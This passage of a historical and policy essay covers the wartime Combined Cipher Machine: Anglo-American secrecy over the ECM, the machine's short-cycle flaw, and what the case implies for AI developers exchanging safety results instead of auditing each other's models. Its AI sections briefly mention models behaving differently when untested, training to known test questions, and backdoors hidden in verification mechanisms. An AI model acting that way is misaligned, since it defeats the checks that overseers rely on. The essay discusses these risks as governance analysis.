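Stone's case for the Armed Forces Security Agency was more about keeping control of the machine. The United States might still be using some form of the ECM in twenty or thirty years, and nobody could predict who would govern any foreign country by then. Once another country had the machine, the Americans could not modify it as easily. They also could not be sure that the other country would guard it properly, or keep it off ships and aircraft where the Americans would never have risked it. It would also be hard to limit which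 countries received the machine, because one meant for Anglo-American use might have to go to Canada and Australia, and possibly even to the French and the Dutch.

Custody was a reasonable concern, since there were signs in 1947 that the British protected cipher equipment less strictly than the Americans did. The two governments agreed on common rules in October 1948, which partly addressed the concern. The theft from an American division at Colmar had shown that American custody was fallible too.

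Friedman answered most of this with the ECM's design premise, that capture of a machine without the day's key was harmless. If that was true, an ECM in London was no threat. AFSAC accepted the premise and conceded in its paper that giving the British the details would probably not change the ECM's security rating at all, because the rating already assumed that an enemy might have a machine. It still called the loss of full control the "great disadvantage" of disclosure. Control was valuable partly because it assured the Americans that no country trying to read their messages would have a machine to study, and AFSAC named the British among the powers that had to be kept from reading them.

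American practice was also more cautious than the premise. After the war the Army withdrew the ECM from exposed posts abroad and sent them a version of the CCM, because Soviet forces might have captured an ECM and discovered how it worked. The Army would not have done this if it had fully believed that capture was harmless. It may simply have been prudent, since the specialists' confidence rested on the codebreaking methods of the day and the machine had to last for decades.

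In 1942 the Navy's own specialists had weighed the danger of losing an ally differently. The head of its cryptologic organisation based his plea for release on the plan "to keep England from falling", treating the risk that Britain might fall as a reason to give it the best communications available. This argument was especially strong that September, because the shared convoy system was already insecure and the CCM was more than a year from general naval use. It was weaker in 1949, when there was time to design something else.

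### How the dispute ended

The panel did not get what it wanted. The Joint Communications-Electronics Committee's *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine*, an undated draft reply from the same panel, refuses both the exchange and the ECM and offers the BCM instead. The American chiefs of staff took that position in October 1949, concluding that release was "not warranted" under the circumstances. The British rejected the BCM because they thought any five-rotor machine was too weak for the long term.

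In December the British suggested a seven-rotor version of either the ECM or the BCM, and again asked for a full exchange. The Joint Communications-Electronics Committee's *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine* (1949), dated 13 December, turned down the seven-rotor ECM, which did not exist and the Americans could not afford to develop. It invited the British to disclose their own new machine and promised them a limited number of American machines if an emergency came before a replacement was ready. It also recommended exchanging information in narrower fields, such as weather reports and merchant shipping.

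Within weeks, JCS 2074/2 formally refused to share the ECM's principles and details. AFSAC dates the paper 10 January 1950, while the conference that met later that year dates it 27 December 1949. One may be the date of the paper and the other the date of its approval.

The British drawings of April 1950 raised the possibility of an adapter between the new British machine and the ECM. AFSAC estimated that the adapter would cost the United States less than $1 million, against about $6 million for the seven-rotor BCM, although the Navy's other needs would have made the total cost about the same either way. The adapter would also have required the Americans to disclose details of the ECM. In June, AFSAC recommended that the Americans stop considering the ECM principle for shared communications and offer the seven-rotor BCM.

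Stone briefed the American delegates on 12 September, before the British arrived for talks. *Second Meeting of the U.S. Plenary Committee* (1950) records his instruction that nobody was to discuss the ECM's principles or disclose anything about it in any form. The ECM was "absolutely 'out of the picture'". Friedman, who attended, asked about other agenda items and suggested a written agreement on how the British might use what they learned, including protection for individual patent rights, but the minutes record no protest from him about the ECM.

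The British accepted the offer. The UK/US Communications Security Conference's *Report to the British Chiefs of Staff* (27 October 1950) recommended the seven-rotor BCM, which it called BRUTUS, as the CCM's successor from 1955. The Americans were to supply models, drawings and all the manufacturing and wiring data for its rotors. The two countries would study the machine's security independently and then exchange technical papers. Neither would disclose the principle beyond the United States and the Commonwealth unless both agreed.

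The delegates exchanged much more than one design. *First Report of Subcommittee B to the Executive Committee* attaches technical descriptions of 29 cipher systems, for uses ranging from small warships to voice radio. Further conferences followed, including the UK/US Communications Security Conference (1953), which met in London after two weeks of informal talks between the two countries' engineers and security experts.

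Disclosure also let the British criticise the American design. By December 1952 the Americans preferred a different successor, ADONIS, which ran on the AFSAM 7, a machine they were already producing. In NSA's *Transcript of Office of Communication Security Conference* (1952), officials discuss a British paper that implied this machine was less secure than it should be. Friedman thought the point deserved an answer and proposed more rotors in each set. He said that if they could start over, they would probably include a plugboard, a panel of movable connections that adds to the settings an enemy must find. ADONIS replaced the CCM in NATO in 1956.

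NSA's *Policy and Procedure for Disclosure of Cryptographic Information to Foreign Nations* (1953), a draft regulation, allowed exchanges with Britain on the subjects approved for the conferences but still barred disclosure of any cryptographic principle reserved for American use. Officials could disclose a new principle only after showing that it was feasible and met an approved need for shared communications, and after a senior official certified that the United States would not want exclusive use of it.

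### What "without inspection" can mean

The British adopted the CCM without receiving an ECM or its drawings, and without any right to take one apart and test it. But they had some idea of how the ECM worked, because the Americans had shown the machine to a British expert and explained it to him before the two countries agreed to build the adapters.

It is also false if it refers to the machine that carried the shared messages, since the British had their own CCMs to study. When the allies chose a successor in 1950, they included independent study by each country in the terms. It is accurate to say that the Americans did not release the ECM to the British.

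## How a fault in the shared part was found

The CCM had a serious weakness, and the allies found it because they had the machine and could experiment with it. They had been much slower to discover the weakness of the cipher it replaced on the Atlantic convoys. The US Navy had accepted British assurances about that cipher.

### Naval Cypher No. 3

The two navies began using Naval Cypher No. 3, the British code-book system for the convoys, in June 1941. Operators disguised its code groups by adding figures from a long table. If two messages used the same stretch of the table, a codebreaker could subtract one message from the other and the added figures would cancel out.

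The American doubts about the cipher, which the British had played down, were justified. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, reports that the Germans had copies of the code book. They could usually read part of a message once they had three that used the same stretch of the table, and sometimes two were enough. They had plenty of material because every convoy crossing produced the same series of sailing telegrams, routes, meeting points and position reports. By December 1942 they were reading 80 per cent of the messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. *OKM 4 SKL III on British Naval Systems*, a report by the German navy's codebreakers, calls the cipher the most important system for the U-boat war. The codebreakers had to treble the staff working on it before results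 came quickly enough to be useful.

Friedman dated the American proof to early 1943, but the codebreakers had only a suspicion then. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* traces that suspicion to the night of 18 February, when German headquarters rearranged three groups of U-boats within half an hour, shortly after Allied commanders had diverted convoy ON 166. The U-boats found the convoy two days later. OP-20-G warned the US fleet's headquarters on 26 February but could not rule out other explanations, because the Germans also learned about convoys from agents, prisoners and reconnaissance.

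The proof came in May, when the Americans deciphered a German message that placed an "expected convoy" at 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west on the evening of the 6th. At the same hour, an escort of convoy HX 237 had reported a position of 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west in Naval Cypher No. 3. The Germans gave positions by grid square, which explains the small difference. The navies replaced the cipher on 10 June, and OP-20-G eventually counted at least 39 confirmed or presumed leaks in the first half of the year.

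OP-20-G could not match the two messages until it had access to the Navy's own convoy files, which nobody had been sending it. The British had also recorded leaks before May, but neither navy acted on them. OP-20-G's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942* reproduces a British list with six cases from that year. The list is dated 18 June 1943, so the British may have confirmed some of the six only after the cipher was out of use.

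The US Navy had the code book and the tables, so in principle it could have tested the cipher itself. But much of the weakness came from how heavily the two navies used the system, and OP-20-G doubted that a complete file of their messages existed anywhere. The Navy got proof of the weakness by reading German messages, a check few users of a cipher can make.

### A machine that repeated itself

In the spring of 1943, while the convoys still depended on the book cipher, the US Naval Computing Machine Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, ran informal experiments on the CCM's period. The period is the number of letters a machine enciphers before its rotors return to their starting positions. Erskine writes that it should have been at least 4,394 but was only 338 with some rotors.

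Once the rotors are back at the start, the machine repeats the same series of substitutions, so letters 1, 339 and 677 of a message all pass through the rotors in the same positions. A codebreaker who knows this can write the message out in rows of 338 letters. Within any column, identical cipher letters must stand for the same letter of the original. A correct guess at a word in one row therefore reveals letters in the others, while a wrong guess tends to produce nonsense there. The Germans had exploited overlaps between messages to read Naval Cypher No. 3, and on a bad day a single long CCM message overlapped itself in the same way.

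Operators sent their text in groups of five letters, which gives the following figures for a 338-letter cycle.

| Length of message | Letters | Times round the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 70 groups | 350 | 1.04 |
| 100 groups | 500 | 1.48 |
| 200 groups | 1,000 | 2.96 |

On 4 June 1943 the Navy limited messages between Dayton and OP-20-G to 100 groups. This reduced the danger but did not remove it, because the last 162 letters of a full-length message would still reuse earlier substitutions. The next year the British adopted a limit of 70 groups, which left an overlap of only 12 letters. A limit of 67 groups, or 335 letters, would have left no overlap.

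### How the notches caused it

OP-20-G's *The Period of the CCM* (1944), which Lieutenant Andrew Gleason submitted on 17 April, explains where the number came from. Motion spread outwards from the middle rotor in the same way on both sides, so following rotors 3, 4 and 5 is enough.

Suppose rotor 3 has ten notches on the side that drives rotor 4. One full turn of rotor 3 takes 26 letters and moves rotor 4 ten places. After 13 turns, or 338 letters, rotor 4 has moved 130 places, which is five full turns, so both rotors are back where they started. Any even number of notches has this effect, because 13 times an even number is a multiple of 26. With an odd number such as 9 or 11, rotor 4 takes 676 letters to return to its starting position, but rotor 5 always returns to its own at the same moment. The rotors had even numbers of notches to avoid rotors 4 and 5 returning together.

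The length of the full period then depends on rotor 5, which moves whenever the operator types a letter while rotor 4 has a notch in the active position. Call rotor 4's positions A to Z. Over 338 letters it spends the same total time, *q* letters, in each of A, C, E and so on, and 26 − *q* letters in each of B, D, F and so on. The value of *q* is the sum of every other gap between the notches on rotor 3. If rotor 4 has *r*₁ notches in the first set of positions and *r*₂ in the second, the number of places rotor 5 moves is

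*q* × *r*₁ + (26 − *q*) × *r*₂.

If this total is a multiple of 26, rotor 5 is back at its start too. If rotor 4 has five notches in each set, the total is 5*q* + 5(26 − *q*) = 130, again five full turns, whatever the value of *q*. If one notch is moved to the other set, so that there are six and four, and *q* is 10, the total is 60 + 64 = 124, which leaves rotor 5 twenty places past its start. It then needs 13 rounds of 338 letters to return to its start, or 4,394 letters, the intended minimum.

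The short cycle could therefore come from either equal numbers of notches in rotor 4's two sets of positions or a *q* of exactly 13. All five rotors repeated only if one of these conditions held on each side of the machine. If it held on one side only, four rotors returned to their earlier positions and the rotor at the other end did not. The key for 17 January 1944 shows such a partial repeat. An analyst recorded the rotors at DHFTK, then at XHFTK 338 letters later, and at RHFTK after another 338.

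Whether a key was bad depended only on the choice and order of the rotors, not on their starting positions. The key list fixed the choice and order for the day, so a bad key affected every message on the circuit until midnight. OP-20-G's *Analysis of CCM Keys* lists the bad days on one circuit between 12 February and 20 April 1944. All five rotors repeated on seven of the 69 days in that period, and exactly four repeated on another 38.

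### Eight months before the British heard

The June 1943 limit on message length covered one American circuit. Erskine found no sign of similar limits elsewhere until early 1944, although the CCM had gone into service in the North Atlantic in November 1943. OP-20-G did not begin a systematic study until 16 January 1944, more than seven months after it had thought the fault serious enough to shorten its own messages.

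OP-20-G's *Material in the C.C.M. File* shows that the British learned of the fault early in February 1944, when OP-20-G told Hugh Alexander during his visit to Washington. Alexander ran the section at Bletchley Park that worked on the German navy's Enigma. His section was the main British user of the CCM link between the two codebreaking organisations, and anyone who broke that link might have learned that the Allies were reading Enigma. He immediately signalled his office to keep messages to 70 groups.

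He also pointed out that a partial repeat could be as dangerous as a full one. To demonstrate this, he took a real message of about 1,000 letters that had gone round the cycle three times, and showed that someone who also had its plain text could begin to recover the rotor wiring.

On 24 March the two organisations agreed on a way to send longer messages. At least every 50 groups, the operator would stop, send five Qs as a signal, and move the rotors to a new setting by a scheme both ends knew. This kept each stretch to at most 250 letters, so they considered it safe to raise the message limit to 200 groups. (Erskine gives 200 as the limit before Alexander's signal, but the American file dates the agreement on 200 to this point.) OP-20-G was also checking each key the day before it was used and warning Bletchley of the bad ones.

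The allies could easily have fixed the fault permanently in 1943 by banning certain rotor orders or cutting the notches differently. The British had their own CCMs by then and could have run the Dayton experiments themselves, but apparently they did not, and the Americans did not tell them about the fault for eight months. Two companies that could both test a shared system would need to agree in advance on how soon each must report its findings.

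Commander J. N. Wenger of OP-20-G reported in May 1944 that the faulty notch patterns had come from a British representative working temporarily in the Navy's cryptographic security section. Wenger had the story second-hand, and an investigation failed to identify the representative. Whoever drew the patterns, the Americans built the rotors, apparently without first working out the period.

### The Americans attack their own machine

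From 1 May to 22 July 1944, a joint US Army and Navy team at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters, tried to break the CCM. In most of its tests, the team assumed that an enemy had captured a machine and the right rotors. It left out the rotors that caused the short cycle, so its results applied to the CCM working as intended.

The team got into the cipher by exploiting moments when all five rotors moved together, which it called "lobsters". The whole stack then turns as a block, so if C was being enciphered as Q, C's neighbour in the alphabet is now enciphered as Q's neighbour. An analyst who has both the plain text and the cipher text can search for this pattern. Lobsters could occur where rotor 3 had notches directly opposite each other on its two sides, and at those points all five rotors moved one time in four.

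Somebody had sent a message of 1,000 groups, five times the limit. Using its plain text, the analysts found the rotor order and the starting positions. They also recovered the wiring from this message, so an enemy would not have needed captured rotors for that attack. They found the rotor order and starting positions again from a day's file of 250 messages, all within the limit. In another test they read two 200-group messages from the cipher text alone, but they had arranged the conditions to make this easier. Four of the five rotors were in step, and the two messages had the same seven letters of plain text in the same place.

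Lieutenant Alfred Clifford, who wrote the report, saw "a small but non-negligible chance" that an enemy with a captured machine might read an occasional day's traffic. He thought it would be unwise to use the CCM for the most revealing reports based on broken enemy ciphers unless the allies made some changes. The team wanted strict enforcement of the 200-group limit, a better way of sending the starting positions, and an end to opposite notches. It also advised that if the enemy captured a set of rotors, the replacements should have new notches as well as new wiring. But nobody had found a practical way to read more than an occasional day's traffic, and Clifford thought the designers "did a very good piece of work".

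Clifford had also studied a mechanical remedy, a rotor basket with an extra connection that let rotor 1 move rotor 4, which the Navy tried out in May. He calculated that with sound rotors this removed the 338-letter repeat and raised the full period to at least 57,122 letters for at least nine in ten choices of rotors. With faulty rotors, a long message still had up to one chance in ten of entering a short cycle, so he would not call that combination secure. The change does not seem to have gone into general use, since the CCM kept its original stepping until 1952.

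### The British test of March 1945

A British study found more bad notches the following spring. On 10 March 1945 someone at Bletchley, probably an American liaison officer, signalled the results to the US Army's codebreakers. The British had examined five sets of ten rotors, one belonging to the Army and four to naval circuits. Of the 50 rotors, 49 had at least one pair of opposite notches, and several had ten. In three of the naval sets, certain rotors also brought back the 338-letter cycle on four of the five positions.

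This was almost eight months after the Arlington Hall team had advised against opposite notches, by which time the US Navy had already made one "anti-lobster" set. One of the faulty sets was not due to come into use until August 1945, so there was still time to correct it.

According to the signal, a Major Babbage at Bletchley had just discovered one of the two causes of the short cycle. A second signal the next day corrected the first, which had matched the causes to the wrong rotors, and added that the Americans had probably known of both since the previous summer. Gleason's paper had explained both in April 1944. Whoever cut the new notches either had not seen the paper or had not applied it. The British study added little to the theory, but it caught faulty rotors that the Americans had kept making after they understood the fault.

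### The German attempt and the stolen truck

The Germans did not benefit from any of this. According to *The Combined Cipher machine*, their navy's codebreakers first recognised CCM traffic in April 1944 and spent the summer studying the groups that carried the starting positions. In October they found seven messages in which these groups were identical. If all seven came from the same day, the rotors had started in the same positions for each, which is the kind of overlap codebreakers look for. They also worked out that the CCM, unlike Enigma, did not encipher and decipher in the same way, but they gave up in January 1945.

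Their failure is weak evidence that the machine was strong, because by then they had few people to spare and concentrated on systems they could already read. Erskine thought the Allies had been lucky.

The Allies were lucky again at Colmar. NSA's *The Colmar Incident* recounts that an unguarded truck carrying the ECM and the CCM rotors disappeared on the night of 5 February 1945, only about four miles from the Germans. Eisenhower gave the search top priority, and soldiers across the theatre checked the serial numbers of trucks. Searchers found the truck abandoned in a wood on 9 March and recovered its two safes from a river that day and on the 20th. Two local men eventually said that a farmer friend had taken the truck to move his furniture. Nobody seemed to have tried to open either safe, so the investigators concluded that the secrets were intact.

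For six weeks the Allies had to assume that the enemy had the stolen set. An enemy with the set would have been in the same position that the Arlington Hall team had put itself in the summer before.

### Doubts, HERMES and retirement

The British doubts of 1947 arose because codebreaking methods were steadily improving. About a year later the US Army's specialists wrote that a solution was still possible in theory, and that with enough people and machines an enemy could recover the keys every day. They recommended changing the rotors more often until something better was ready.

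The HERMES modification came into force on 1 October 1952. According to NATO's *Plan for the Employment of the Combined Cipher Machine* (1952), a mechanic could make the change to a Typex adapter in under an hour. Rotor 2 now moved rotor 5, and rotor 4 moved rotor 1. By Gleason's arithmetic, this would not have lengthened the cycle, because rotor 3 still drove the rotors that moved the two end rotors.

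The new key procedure probably did more for security. The operator chose five letters at random, set the day's rotors to them and enciphered ten letters from the key list. He then used the result to look up the five rotors for that one message, and their starting positions, in a printed table. A bad rotor order would therefore affect a single message instead of a whole day's traffic. Operators enciphered top-secret messages twice. Besides the larger set of rotors, the plan included new ones with movable notch rings from May 1953. It allowed messages of 300 groups, long enough to repeat a 338-letter cycle more than four times, so the planners presumably believed the cycle was no longer a danger.

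In 1955 NATO judged that the CCM's security depended largely on these procedures and that its cryptographic principle was not strong. Triantafyllopoulos cites evidence that the Soviet Union may have been reading messages sent on the models that the US State Department and American military attachés used in the 1950s, but he does not treat this as proven.

The ADONIS machine, later called the KL-7, replaced the CCM in NATO on 1 July 1956. Crypto Museum's *TSEC/KL-7* describes eight rotors, seven of which moved irregularly. A few CCMs were kept for weather reports and as a reserve until 1962, when NATO ordered their disposal because they were worn out and there were too few spare parts and trained mechanics to maintain them.

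## The argument from the cipher machine to AI, premise by premise

The CCM is a tempting precedent because it let two wary partners exchange secrets for more than twelve years while one of them kept its best machine to itself. AI developers guard their weights much as the Americans guarded the ECM, and they would find it easier to agree on an exchange of results than on an audit. Someone who wanted to use the precedent could argue as follows:

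1. Britain and the United States obtained a shared secret message service although the Americans did not release the ECM.
2. What AI developers need from one another can also pass between them as outputs, such as test results.
3. The developer that receives these outputs can check them without examining the model.
4. The developer that sends them has little motive to distort them.
5. An adapter, here an agreed set of tests, formats and procedures, can therefore stand in for audited access.

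This version still holds under the corrected historical record, because it depends only on the fact that the Americans withheld the machine and its drawings.

If the claims about AI in steps 2 to 4 are true, the conclusion follows without the historical example. The CCM matters only if it makes those claims easier to believe, by showing that similar claims were true in 1943 for reasons that still apply.

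### What the ECM's secrecy had to do with it

The Americans withheld the ECM, but that had little to do with why the CCM worked. Combined messages never used the ECM's cipher, so they would have been no easier to read if the Americans had published the ECM's complete design in 1943.

The British depended on the Americans in other ways. A careless American operator could send a message long enough to help a codebreaker break the cipher, and careless staff at a headquarters could lose the deciphered text. But anyone who shares a secret runs these risks with the recipient, and the British would have run them even with an ECM on every ship.

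An AI equivalent of the CCM would be something like an encrypted line that two companies use to report incidents to each other. Both could take the line apart and test it, and it would work no matter what they kept secret about their models. Neither would learn from the line itself whether the other's model was safe.

### A channel or knowledge of the model

A British captain could decipher a CCM message to find out where the convoy was going without needing to learn anything about the ECM. But a developer reads a rival's test results to learn about the rival's model, which it cannot examine.

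Suppose a company reports that its model refused 980 out of 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. Even if the figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret. An attacker who can try 50 times, with an independent 2 per cent chance each time, has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The recipient would also need information that the figure doesn't provide, namely whether the company tested the version that customers will use, whether the requests resembled those of a determined attacker, whether the company ran the test five times and reported the best result, and whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

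Developers can share some useful information as outputs, because the recipient will apply it to its own model. If a company finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards, it can send the prompt to a competitor, which can test it immediately. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests another example. If countries agreed on what counts as an AI incident, each could run its own monitoring system and still use the others' reports.

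This kind of exchange resembles the CCM fairly closely, and rivals could probably do much more of it. But it does not help a company decide whether to hold back a release on the understanding that a competitor is doing the same, because that decision requires assurance about the competitor's model and conduct.

### Self-checking outputs

An output is self-checking if the recipient can tell whether it is good by looking at it. CCM messages were self-checking in one respect. When the operator had the wrong rotors or starting position, the machine printed effectively random letters. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, six-letter strings. If English had as many as 20,000 six-letter words, about one random string in 15,400 would be a word, and the chance of three such words in a row would be about one in 3.7 trillion. An operator who saw CONVOY followed by more English could be sure that the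 two machines agreed.

A readable message showed him that the machines worked together, but not that their messages were secure. An enemy with a captured machine and the current key could have sent him a false order that deciphered perfectly. The 338-letter repeat also left no trace in the deciphered text, so nobody would have had reason to suspect it, however many messages they read.

A safety result doesn't turn into gibberish when something has gone wrong. Say the recipient thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's new model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and the rival reports that its tests found no such ability. Assume that a thorough test would miss the ability one time in ten, that a hasty test would miss it seven times in ten, and that neither would ever find an ability that was not there. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous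 is:

- with a thorough test, 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 per cent;
- with a hasty test, 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15 per cent.

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. The recipient reads the same sentence in both cases, so cannot tell which percentage applies. An attested evaluation would not solve this, because a company can prove that it ran a test even if the test was hasty.

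Reports of danger are easier to check than reports of safety. A company that says its model can find serious flaws in other people's software can show one to an expert, who can confirm it. To support the claim that its model cannot find such flaws, the company can only show failed attempts, which could mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. Much of what a worried competitor would like to know is what a model cannot do.

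### Allies and competitors

A recipient needs to check less if the sender has no reason to mislead. The wartime partners had little reason to mislead each other about the CCM, because both would have lost ships if it had been insecure. Even so, they sometimes withheld what they knew. According to an NSA publication in the series *United States Cryptologic History*, Britain at first refused to discuss Enigma with American codebreakers. It changed its mind after the Americans disclosed that they had solved Purple, the cipher Japan used for its most important diplomatic messages, and gave the British a copy of the machine they had built to read it.

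The American Army and Navy also kept secrets from each other, though they served the same government and expected to fight in the same war. Mucklow writes that in October 1935 Friedman and Rowlett explained the idea behind the ECM to a group of naval officers. When Rowlett asked months later what had become of it, Friedman told him that the Navy saw operational difficulties and was not sure the idea would work. In 1939 a naval officer sketched the Navy's new cipher machine for Rowlett and asked his opinion. It was Rowlett's own invention, but the officer believed that a Navy man had thought of it.

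A common interest also gives little protection against honest mistakes. The British who played down the American doubts about Naval Cypher No. 3 were probably sincere, since they were losing ships to the same U-boats, but confirming their sincerity would not have made the Americans any safer.

AI companies share some interests, since an accident at one could lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. But they also compete for customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, argues that economic competition would drive AI development even if nations overcame their military rivalry.

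Suppose two companies agree to delay their next models for three months, which costs each of them $100 million in sales. If one releases anyway, it avoids that loss and takes another $400 million in business from the company that waited. A company that has secretly stopped testing could therefore gain $500 million by telling its competitor that it is still testing.

Most distortion would not require a lie. A company could spend two days on a test that needed two weeks and then report the result accurately. It could also choose tests it expected its model to pass.

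Senders also have reasons to be honest. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have reputations to protect, employees may go to the press, and many of the people who run safety tests care about the answer. Because these restraints work best when somebody is likely to discover the truth, they are weakest for results that an outsider cannot check, which is also where a recipient most needs the sender to be honest.

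### Churchill's messages to Roosevelt

The British relied on the ECM for Churchill's messages to Roosevelt, which the American embassy in London enciphered, though not for CCM traffic. (For part of the war the embassy seems to have had an older American machine, the M-134-A, but the British had no control over that either.) Mucklow describes a second case from the Battle of the Atlantic. Americans used ECMs to send U-boat signals intercepted in Britain and at sea to Washington, where the Navy deciphered them, and to send the resulting intelligence back across the ocean. If the Germans had read that traffic, they would have learned that the Allies were reading Enigma.

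This is much better evidence for the argument than the CCM. Britain trusted some of its most important secrets to a machine that its own experts could not take apart, and no evidence has emerged that the Germans read any of the messages.

But the British had more reason for confidence than the recipient of a rival's safety results usually would. The Americans had shown Tiltman the machine and explained its principle. They also used the ECM for their own most important secrets, so a weakness in it would have hurt them at least as badly as the British.

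More importantly, the danger for Churchill was that Germany would read his message, and the Americans, who owned the machine, wanted to prevent that as much as he did. He was not trying to protect himself from them, since he was writing to their president and the embassy staff had his text in front of them when they enciphered it. A company that relies on a rival's account of the rival's model is in a different position, because the rival supplying the reassurance is also the possible source of the danger.

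Churchill had other ways to reach Roosevelt. Finest Hour (2013), a magazine about Churchill, reports that the leaders' written messages went by secure teletype, diplomatic cable or courier, and that the two men could also talk by telephone.

The good outcome does not prove that the British were right to be confident. The US Navy had trusted its ally about Naval Cypher No. 3 and been wrong.

### If the ECM had had a hidden flaw

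If a mistake in the ECM's wiring had cut off the signal to one of the five cipher rotors at certain settings of the index rotors, that rotor would never have moved on days with those settings, and the cipher would have been weaker than its designers believed. Since every ECM would have contained the same mistake, Washington would still have deciphered Churchill's messages without trouble.

Several groups of people might have found the flaw, with very different chances of success.

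| Who | What they had to work with | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill's staff | Their own text and the replies | None |
| Tiltman | An explanation of the principle | Very small, because the principle was sound |
| British codebreakers | Churchill's text and, if they could get it, the matching cipher text | Some |
| American engineers and codebreakers | The machine, its rotors and its wiring diagrams | Good, if they looked |
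| German codebreakers | Intercepted cipher text | Some, but they would have kept it secret |
| Allied readers of enemy messages | Enemy reports of success | Some, but only after the damage had begun |

The British codebreakers could have tried to break the ECM. They would have had the plain text as well as the cipher text, while Friedman broke Hebern's machine from cipher text alone. But they would have been attacking an ally's cipher, probably without permission, and if they had failed, they would not have known whether the ECM was strong or they had missed a weakness.

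Evidence from enemy messages was valuable but hard to rely on. Mucklow quotes a Japanese naval attaché in Berlin who reported on 24 January 1942 that the Germans had recently had some success with British naval systems. His report came more than a year before the US Navy had proof about the convoy cipher, although it is unclear when the Americans read it. For the ECM, the reassuring evidence came mostly after the fighting. According to a German signals unit's war diary, the unit began studying American five-letter messages, very likely from the ECM, in March 1944 and dropped the work as unprofitable that September.

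The developer's own staff are likewise the people best placed to find a flaw in a closed AI model. Outsiders may learn of it later from an accident, much as the navies learned about their convoy cipher from German messages. A reviewer with the model's weights and records would be like a British engineer with an ECM on his workbench, who could have set the index rotors, pressed a few hundred keys and noticed that one rotor never moved. The reviewer's job is harder, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour through its weights the way an engineer traces a wire. Access is also useful only to someone who uses it, and the British apparently failed to use their access to their own CCMs in 1943.

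### A narrower claim

A defender of the precedent can concede all this and still make the smaller claim that two partners can build and inspect a shared part while each keeps its own design closed. The CCM supports this well, since both countries had it and both eventually studied its weaknesses. The word "partners" can overstate the collaboration, though, because a single American laboratory designed both adapters.

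For AI, the shared part might be a secure line for incident reports or the software that runs safety tests. Bucknall and colleagues mention that an international network of government AI safety institutes has already used two members' test software, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*, in a pilot exercise. They think rivals would find it easier to cooperate on shared protocols and verification mechanisms (technical procedures for confirming claims about an AI system) than on infrastructure or the evaluations themselves.

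Working on a verification mechanism together can help each side trust it, but it also lets either side insert a hidden weakness that would allow it to pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor" and suggest developing the mechanism in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. The allies had a milder version of this problem with the CCM, whose faulty notch patterns were said to have come from an unidentified British representative. There is no reason to suspect sabotage, but investigators could not question him.

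If both companies may inspect a test's questions, the company under test can train its model to answer them, a problem that cipher machines do not have. Kerckhoffs's rule offers a partial solution. The companies could agree openly on how to write and score the questions, but keep the questions themselves secret and change them often, as the allies did with their keys. Someone other than the company under test would then have to hold the questions.

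Even if two companies could inspect a test suite and confirm that it was perfect, a company without access to the model being tested would still have to trust the other's report of the results.

### Encryption standards, nuclear locks and observation flights

Most of the published work on precedents for AI cooperation looks at nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. Critics of these comparisons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect and that private companies do much of the development. Hatz answers that a comparison can be valuable even between very different fields, because it can supply useful concepts, warn against policies that will not work and make ambitious proposals respectable. That is a good reason to study the CCM, but it is not enough to support the five-step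 argument, which recommends an arrangement for one field because it worked in another. Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires a much closer similarity.

If anything, the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties are precedents for audited access, since both rely on inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers them the strongest models for binding AI agreements. Researchers disagree about how well inspection would work for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that nuclear plants and materials give inspectors something physical to check, whereas software is hard to observe and large-scale computing is only partly visible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker, who is more hopeful and thinks that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed.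 The same work cites Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none of them was a perfect fit for AI.

Encryption standards are closer to the CCM. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries have developed them together through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) while maintaining their own secure implementations. The best-known open effort is the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST chose in a public competition between 1997 and 2000. Cryptographers from around the world submitted fifteen ciphers and tried to break one another's, and a Belgian design won. Every competitor could study every cipher in full, so the competition is a precedent for inspecting a shared component but not for trusting one that is closed to inspection.

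Anyone who builds a shared part with a rival risks the rival hiding a back door in it, and cryptography has a likely example. In 2005 ISO adopted a standard that included Dual EC, an NSA-promoted method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Two years later two Microsoft researchers showed from the published design that whoever chose certain constants could have kept a secret that made the output predictable, but they could not tell whether anyone had. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had done so.

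In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers could also use the idea in their own weapons without inspecting an American one, just as an AI developer can use a competitor's warning without seeing the competitor's model. Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compared cases of this kind involving the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary of the findings, more complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing its secrets. The ECM fits this pattern, since the Americans explained its principle in one demonstration but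 continued to withhold the details.

The Open Skies Treaty dealt with the harder problem of learning what a rival has. It allows its members to make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carries no weapons and only the agreed sensors, whose resolution the treaty limits. Both countries can therefore examine the shared instrument, as the British and Americans could with the CCM, but the observing country can also use it to learn about the other's territory.

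## What a developer can learn by testing a rival's model

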